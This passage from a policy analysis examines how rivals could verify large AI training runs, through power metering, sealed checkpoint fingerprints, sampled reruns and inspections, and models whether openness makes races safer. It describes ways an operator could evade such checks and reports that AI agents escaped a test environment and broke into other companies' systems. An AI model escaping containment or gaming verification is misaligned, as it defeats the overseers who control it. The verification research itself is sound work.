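### During the run

The observer should choose the day of the second visit and give perhaps 24 hours' notice. The visitors would read the meters, check the seals and recount the racks in a few halls. They could also clamp a coil around the power cables of racks in different halls and compare the readings. A hall whose power draw followed a different pattern from the others would be doing something other than the declared run, though filler computation could hide the difference.

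The visitors might then ask for a five-minute pause. The example site would lose about 33,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.004% of the run, plus the time needed to restart. Any hall that kept working would not be part of the run, but a hall that paused might not be either, since an operator hiding a second job could pause both at once.

None of this identifies the model. The operator could show the visitors a graph of the model's error falling steadily, but the graph might come from a different run. The visitors need a record of the model itself to link the machines to the declared training.

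### Sealed records of the model

During training, operators regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A full set of checkpoints is a history of the run, but no operator would give it to a rival, because the last one is the finished model. The MIRI draft requires developers to supply checkpoints on request to the treaty's technical body, and requires that body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Together, these carelessly drafted clauses could give each country the other's models.

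Digital fingerprints, which Harack and colleagues call cryptographic commitments, avoid the problem. Like the codes that could protect delayed meter data, they would expose any later change to a file, and they reveal nothing useful about its contents. Combined with the partial re-running that Scher and Thiergart describe, it could work as follows:

1. Every ten minutes the operator saves a checkpoint and immediately sends its fingerprint to the observer. The operator does the same for the training code and data. The files themselves stay at the site under both sides' seals.
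2. After the run, the observer picks some of the ten-minute intervals at random.
3. For each one, the operator takes the checkpoints from its start and end, and the code and data used in between, to a neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints.
4. The same computers repeat the ten minutes of training from the first checkpoint and compare the result with the second. Only the answer, "match" or "no match", leaves the building.

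The example run has 12,960 such intervals. If the operator had invented 5% of them, checking 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Repeating 60 intervals would take 4 million accelerator-hours, about 0.5% of the original run. A neutral data centre with 10,000 similar accelerators would need about 17 days. At 10 terabytes each, the checkpoints would fill at least 130 petabytes of storage, which is not much for a site with 400,000 accelerators.

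The comparison cannot be exact. A different arrangement of chips adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so even an honest rerun gives slightly different results. The test has to allow for small differences, and a clever operator might exploit that allowance to claim training that never happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the tests needed to catch such fakes among the problems researchers still have to solve.

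A match would also show only that someone had done the declared training by the time the observer received the fingerprints, not that the machines in these halls had done it. The visit helps because visitors can demand a checkpoint at a moment they choose and compare the halls' activity with the declared schedule. An operator who wanted to use the site for something else would then have to do the declared run elsewhere, which would need another gigawatt of power. Chips that signed fingerprints of their own memory would make the link between the training and these machines much stronger, but Scher and Thiergart estimate they are one to five years away.

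The neutral data centre does not exist yet either. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the observer supplies and guards the computers in an inner room, while the host controls the space around it, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves. Scher and Thiergart allow one to six years to build something similar. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a pilot system that repeats declared work on a single rack of NVIDIA H200s. Amodo has an interest in promoting this technology, and its pilot is far short of 5,600 racks. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes both the failures and the successes.

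### After the run

The host would invite the visitors back when it announced that the run had ended. They would read the energy total, check that the seals were intact and count the racks again, since accelerators added partway through would have made the run larger than planned. They would also take the fingerprint of the last checkpoint and choose which intervals of the run the neutral data centre would repeat. The visit would promptly confirm that the site had been busy, but the observer would have to wait a few weeks for the data centre's results to confirm what the site had been running.

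Visitors could see whether the power load had fallen or lost its regular pattern, but they would have to take the operator's word that the run was over, because a finished run looks the same as a paused one. Comparing the released model with the last checkpoint's fingerprint would not settle the question, because further training before release would change the model's weights and the two would not match. The observer could follow the model further only if the host also announced the later rounds of training.

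### What visitors could not find out

Even if visitors were allowed to read all the data and code, they would struggle to work out what a model was for. The example run would process about 100 trillion tokens if the model had 5 trillion adjustable numbers, so people could read only a tiny sample of the data. The code would be shorter but would not reveal much more, since the same program can train models for very different purposes. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors check whether the code uses only approved techniques, which they might be able to determine.

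They also could not tell how capable the model would be. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities than operations, but concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Testing the finished model helps only partly, because abilities were still outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them, as MIRI wrote in its 2026 summary.

A visit to a declared site also doesn't show what is happening at other sites. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily show that it has something, but finds it very hard to prove that it doesn't. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s (NVIDIA chips introduced in 2022), but are unsure about one with 1,000. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is 1% of the example run and three times the EU's threshold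 for systemic risk.

The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, which a country must open within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council that approves them decides by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats inspections of suspected sites as only a supplement to other methods, partly because inspectors first need to know where to look.

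Later training would be just as hard to follow if it were done in small pieces. Harack and colleagues warn that a developer could divide one large project into a thousand small jobs, and suggest checking a random sample of small jobs. That would require continuing access to everything a site runs, far more than three visits would provide. Scher and colleagues consider later training important enough to limit separately. Their draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new ones.

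### What the host would give away

Inspection rules can let a host cover or withhold unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Arms controllers call this managed access. But inspectors can't check what the host covers or withholds.

| What visitors could learn | How the host could protect it | What the observer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip types and numbers | Cover the labels and let visitors count closed racks | The chips' peak rate, and so any independent estimate of the run's size |
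| Network layout | Show the cables between halls but hide the wiring inside them | Evidence that all the racks in a hall can work on one job |
| Cooling design | Close the plant rooms and screen the pipes along the route | Assurance that the closed rooms contain no extra racks |
| Staff practices | Provide a few trained escorts who answer only agreed questions | The chance to notice contradictions or hear a warning |
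| The model's weights | Ban electronics, search visitors as they leave and keep them away from running racks | A close look at the machines while they train |

The host loses least by revealing the number of chips, which it has already declared. Revealing their type may be more awkward. Belfield notes that inspections could show whether anyone had smuggled chips past export controls, which would give a Chinese operator with restricted American chips a strong reason to cover the labels.

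Network layout is worth more to a competitor, because it shows how the operator got 400,000 chips to work together. An observer could accept covered wiring inside the halls if the coils showed that power use rose and fell together across all the racks. Checking a site's plans and visiting it during construction would partly make up for closed plant rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear facilities to make sure that they have no hidden rooms, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same for data centres. Inspectors would be too late to do this at sites already running.

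Restrictions on talking to staff would deprive the observer of a useful check on the declaration. Many people work on a large model, and the same study counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A false declaration would require many of them to keep quiet or lie consistently. The host could allow private interviews limited to a short list of agreed questions, such as whether the run began on the declared date. Employees who feared their own government might still give the answers it wanted.

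The greatest danger is that visits bring a rival's people close to the machines that hold the model's weights. A visitor might steal a copy, plant a device that helps someone else steal one later, or sabotage the run. AI companies' security was weak even without such visits. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, so none could count on stopping criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

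The safest remedy is to let visitors into the halls only after the weights have been removed from the machines. The operator would save a checkpoint, clear the machines' memory and restart training once the visitors had left the halls. A six-hour stop would lengthen the example run by about 0.3%. During the stop, the visitors could open racks and inspect seals, and after training resumed they could watch the meters from another room. They could not hold a coil against a running machine, so the observer would rely more on instruments it had installed before the run.

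Some hosts would still refuse, and a refusal would not prove guilt. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared their findings about his security forces would help foreign powers attack his regime. They advise keeping AI machines away from military equipment and other sensitive sites, so that a later inspection exposes less.

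### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies in 2026, though not to check declarations for a foreign government. The arrangements suggest that a developer will, on terms it has agreed to, let outsiders have regular contact with its staff, which is closer contact than a visitor counting racks would need.

Inspectors from a rival state are much harder to accept. Removing a secret from an evaluator's report hides it from readers, but the evaluator has already seen it. A company can accept that if it chose the evaluator and can enforce a confidentiality agreement in its own country's courts. An inspector from a rival government would report to that government and could pass on secrets that had been removed from the written report. Managed access for foreign inspectors therefore has to keep them from seeing secrets at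 all, which makes it stricter and lets them learn less.

The two companies also invited their evaluators, whereas American nuclear power stations have to accept two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for continuous monitoring of private sites, but those inspectors work for the operator's own government. For foreign visits, Washington or Beijing would have to compel its companies to admit visitors from the other side, or persuade them that the other side's companies were doing the same.

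According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced automated AI development, but this request falls short of agreeing to admit Chinese inspectors. The evaluators already inside the companies could not replace those inspectors, because Beijing would have little reason to trust people an American company had chosen. Both sides might accept a mixed team if each government could reject individual members, as the MIRI draft allows for challenge inspections.

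## Whether being observed makes rivals safer

All three measures have drawbacks for the host, which accepts them in the hope of reassuring its rival. A government that fears the worst about the other side may rush its own work and cut its safety tests short. The argument is plausible, but the researchers who have modelled it find that it holds only under certain conditions.

### How open a state can afford to be

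In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, when arming is expensive, most would gain by agreeing to do less of it, and with enough inspectors each could check that the other was complying. They argue that inspections reveal more than whether a rival is complying. A visit that shows a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

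Their model has an observer and a host that could arm in secret. If future gains and losses count as much as present ones, an agreement deters the host from cheating when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the probability that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the probability that the observer detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and it is the most the host can lose by being caught. G is the value of success to the host, and k is the cost of trying.

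Suppose that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the observer must be able to detect at least 33% of such efforts. If the chance is 20%, so that a rival could gain an advantage sooner, the observer must be able to detect at least 88%.

There is also an upper limit on openness. If the host reveals too much, the observer may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to deter the host from cheating is below this limit. In the model, if the host's openness revealed only whether it was complying, it could always open up enough to make an agreement work, however tempting it was to cheat.

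Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run low. Ministers feared that France would see this and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Both sides signed the INF Treaty only after settling for narrower access, such as the scanner at Votkinsk.

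These cases show that the trade-off mattered in important negotiations. They are weaker evidence that the trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and many other things were at stake in each.

How severe the trade-off is at a data centre depends on what else is on the site. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for controlling its military uses. Daley draws on it to contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He puts AI data centres between the two, because the buildings are conspicuous but may serve intelligence analysts and the armed forces as well as customers. A site that a company uses only for commercial models would have fewer military secrets to expose.

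The model also needs adapting, because it concerns agreements to limit arms and the three measures set no limits. Daley considers a bargain in which each side must announce training runs above a certain size but may carry out as many as it likes. He thinks this would appeal to both sides if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have good reason to refuse.

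False alarms are another difficulty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the observer never accuses an honest host. They say a modest number of false alarms would not change their results, but a high number would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a host that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. The rule for responding to an alarm would therefore matter almost as much as the detection rate for the meters and chip sensors tested in 2026.

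### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

Even if openness had no other drawbacks, it might not make the observer more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's level of safety. If it fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

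A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the equilibrium choices are simple:

- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at that capability divided by 1 + e.
- If both capabilities are known, the leader sets its safety at the size of its lead divided by e.

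In both cases safety cannot exceed 1.

Suppose µ = 2, e = 1, the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival has 1.4. A leader who can't see the rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. A leader who can see that its lead is only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. But if the rival's capability were only 0.4, a leader who could see this would choose full safety, and the risk would fall from 25% to zero.

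The average over all possible pairs of teams depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |

Seeing the rival makes the race safer only in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk was lowest when teams didn't even know their own capability, but no agreement between governments could arrange that.

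In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, each rival is equally likely to win, and when m is very large, even a tiny lead guarantees victory, as in the older model.

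Openness does better when luck is included. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, seeing the rival lowers the risk of disaster if m is below about 6 and raises it if m is higher. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. So in this example, visibility makes the race safer unless small leads strongly affect who wins.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds, using a different model, that the degree of hostility matters. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is not very capable, the trailing rival avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up.

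### Missiles, Sputnik and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information would have removed the original reason for the rush.

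The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect. The United States had known about the Soviet satellite programme but had underestimated it. Once the Americans saw how close the race was, they sped up their own programme and launched their first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six bombs without setting off a race with its rivals.

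These examples show how the model's forces might work, but they don't test the model, since each race had many other causes. The missile example is partly evidence against it, because the United States knew by 1961 that it was well ahead but kept building, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

### How well the models fit training runs

The racing models assume that a state can see exactly how capable its rival is, but the three measures give only a rough estimate of how much computing the rival uses. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the efficiency with which developers turn computing into capability may be growing at least tenfold a year. A state that compared only the sizes of training runs might therefore think the race was close when one side was far ahead, and cut its safety tests for no reason.

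None of the measures shows how careful the rival is being. A meter reading looks the same whether the rival plans six months of tests or none, and visitors who count racks learn little about its testing either. The rival would also have to share its test results or safety plans to reassure the observer that it is being careful.

The models are also too simple in other ways. They treat capability as fixed, but a government that sees a rival's new data centre can respond by building another. They also describe one race with one winner, whereas developers train and release one model after another. When Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that the loser's carelessness also adds to the risk, the danger increased. That assumption seems closer to AI, where a company in second place can still cause an accident.

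Companies also compete with others in their own country. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes two races, one among each country's companies and another between the two countries. Even if Washington knew that no large training run was under way in China, an American company would still have to worry about its competitors at home.

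The model's result depends most on its assumption about how decisive a lead is. IFP estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China and has roughly ten times as much computing power. If the country behind can keep catching up, a small lead is not decisive, and the model supports openness. But if AI takes over most AI research, a small lead might grow quickly. Openness would then be most dangerous when governments were most anxious to see what their rivals were doing.

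That is a reason to begin by sharing information that is unlikely to start a race. Knowing a declared site's size and past electricity use would help correct exaggerated fears, while seeing live progress on a training run that is about to overtake the observer's own could provoke a race. Rivals can't guarantee that the information will always be reassuring, but they can agree on how recent it will be.

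### Spies among the inspectors

A state that admits observers may expose its armed forces, its intelligence services or even its leaders, as well as commercial secrets.

Saddam Hussein had some reason to fear that United Nations weapons inspectors would help his enemies. The United States was supporting opponents who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. The Iraqi office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of Saddam's personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected.

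Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials mostly took its obstruction of inspections as proof that it had weapons to hide. The United States invaded in 2003.

Daley writes that a monitor checking a training run might learn how quickly the host country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. The monitor can store this data and examine it years later with better AI, so the host has to consider current and future methods of analysis.

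Better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. In Daley's account, a host that fears what better analysis could reveal releases less data. The observer is then less certain and asks for more access, which makes the host more afraid. He recommends designing each instrument so that the host can check what it collected, kept and passed on. He also wants independent tests of how much an observer could deduce by combining many harmless-looking reports.

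Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the problem. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and the CIA still infiltrated their team. A neutral body for AI would need strong protection against infiltration by both governments.

### Targets and timetables

Attackers have already found and hit data centres in wartime without the help of a treaty. In March 2026, during the Iran war, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

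Declaring a large site's location would therefore give an attacker little help. Detailed plans of transformers and cooling plants would be more useful, because damage to a few hard-to-replace parts could stop all the computers. Visitors could also learn about guards, doors and the routes between halls.

How useful the dates of a run are to an attacker depends on the attacker's aim. Destroying the power supply halfway through a run delays it, but the operator keeps the last saved copy of the model and can continue from it once the site is repaired or on other machines. If the operator saves a copy every ten minutes, the attack erases at most ten minutes of completed training.

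Notifying rivals when a training run ends would tell a foreign intelligence service when to try hardest to steal the model's weights, which become most valuable near the end of a run. IFP warns that well-resourced states can already steal weights from AI companies. An agreement to announce completed runs would therefore increase the need for better security.

Live power readings would create another risk, because an attacker could see at once whether an attack had worked. Delaying the readings by a week or two would remove this advantage.

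### Visibility as support for a threat

Some strategists want rivals to see each other's AI projects partly so that they can threaten those projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, makes this case, arguing that no great power would let another gain overwhelming AI capabilities, because it could sabotage the rival's project first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Possible responses range from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres.

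Such a threat can deter a state only if its rival would notice a dangerous project in time. Openness could also prevent unnecessary attacks by showing that a site was doing ordinary work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommended transparency between rivals, possibly with AI inspectors that would reveal as little as possible.

Deterrence through sabotage is a strange kind of reassurance for a host, because it depends on the data centre remaining vulnerable. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, anything that makes an attack easier counts against openness. A government that accepted visitors for the sake of stability might still bury or disperse its most important machines, making them harder to see and to attack.

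Critics have focused on whether states would see enough. Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that outsiders lack reliable signs of a rival's progress, so a state might miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false one. Abecassis, of MIRI, warned in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI systems improving themselves might advance too fast for a rival to recognise the danger and respond. If so, states would need an earlier warning sign, and a large training run is one of the few that outsiders might be able to measure. But large runs at commercial data centres are also normal business, so treating one as grounds for an attack would be reckless.

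### What people asked for in 2026

Support for slowing AI development grew among the people building it after a security incident in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training as a result.

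A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The number of signatures later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It called for international tools but did not specify them, so signing it did not mean agreeing to foreign meters or visitors.

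IFP took up the request and proposed a programme in which government and industry would build test clusters and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify. In one proposed competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use small clusters, with prizes for those who cheated undetected and those who caught the cheats. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on verifying AI computing, even by optimistic counts. It also wants American intelligence agencies to get better at finding foreign data centres without help.

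The same report recommends extending the American lead, which IFP thinks could exceed two years in the best case. In the racing models, a wide and visible lead makes the leader more careful. But IFP would extend the lead largely through tighter export controls, which Beijing regards as hostile, and more enmity raises the risk. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper published on 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers describe verification as a way to widen the scope for cooperation (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say that these methods vary in maturity, and that finding some that both countries can accept will take more research and testing. The paper is significant partly because Chinese and Western researchers were able to agree on these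 points.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* was more hopeful in 2023. It argued that if governments prepared, they could reduce the problems of checking AI agreements to a level they had managed with nuclear weapons. They would need affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and an incomplete first system that they could quickly extend when they had the political will.

Several analysts want governments to exchange much less. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends regular meetings where technical experts compare tests and safeguards without negotiating commitments. It adopts the idea of "AI safety in parallel" from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Each country would take steps for its own reasons and tell the other about them. A government could release monthly power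 totals this way, but it would be unlikely to admit foreign inspectors without the same access in return.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants "clear limits to what each side shares". He would have experts discuss how to organise tests for dangerous abilities, but withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University in China, proposes emergency contact points and safe places for scientists to meet, including in other countries, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, but does not propose inspections.

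Opponents of arms control doubt that any of this would restrain a determined rival. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. The paper is about arms control in general, and its first point has less force against a measure that imposes no limits. The second applies directly, because an observer that found an unannounced run but kept quiet to protect the talks would gain little from having seen it.

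### What officials have said about access

On 8 September 2026 Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). His reason would be weaker if the US government could see whether Chinese companies had stopped training. Reuters reported before the talks that the United States had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information about cyberattacks, an arrangement that would leave the checking to the companies.

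Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to set up monitoring and early warning systems. According to Xiao, however, Beijing had not publicly set out specific aims for the talks by early September. In a post, the state broadcaster China Central Television asked whether the United States should submit companies such as Anthropic to third-party audits before asking China to restrict its models and disclose their risks. The post did not offer similar openness from Chinese companies. The Center for American Progress reads it as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the talks.

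Both governments would also need an organisation to receive the data and judge it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither has one with both the technical skill and the authority to act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing advanced models but can't regulate them. Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations while the government worked out a new, partly classified review process. China has no evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society expects one or two years of talks to produce a few narrow confidence-building measures, probably starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.
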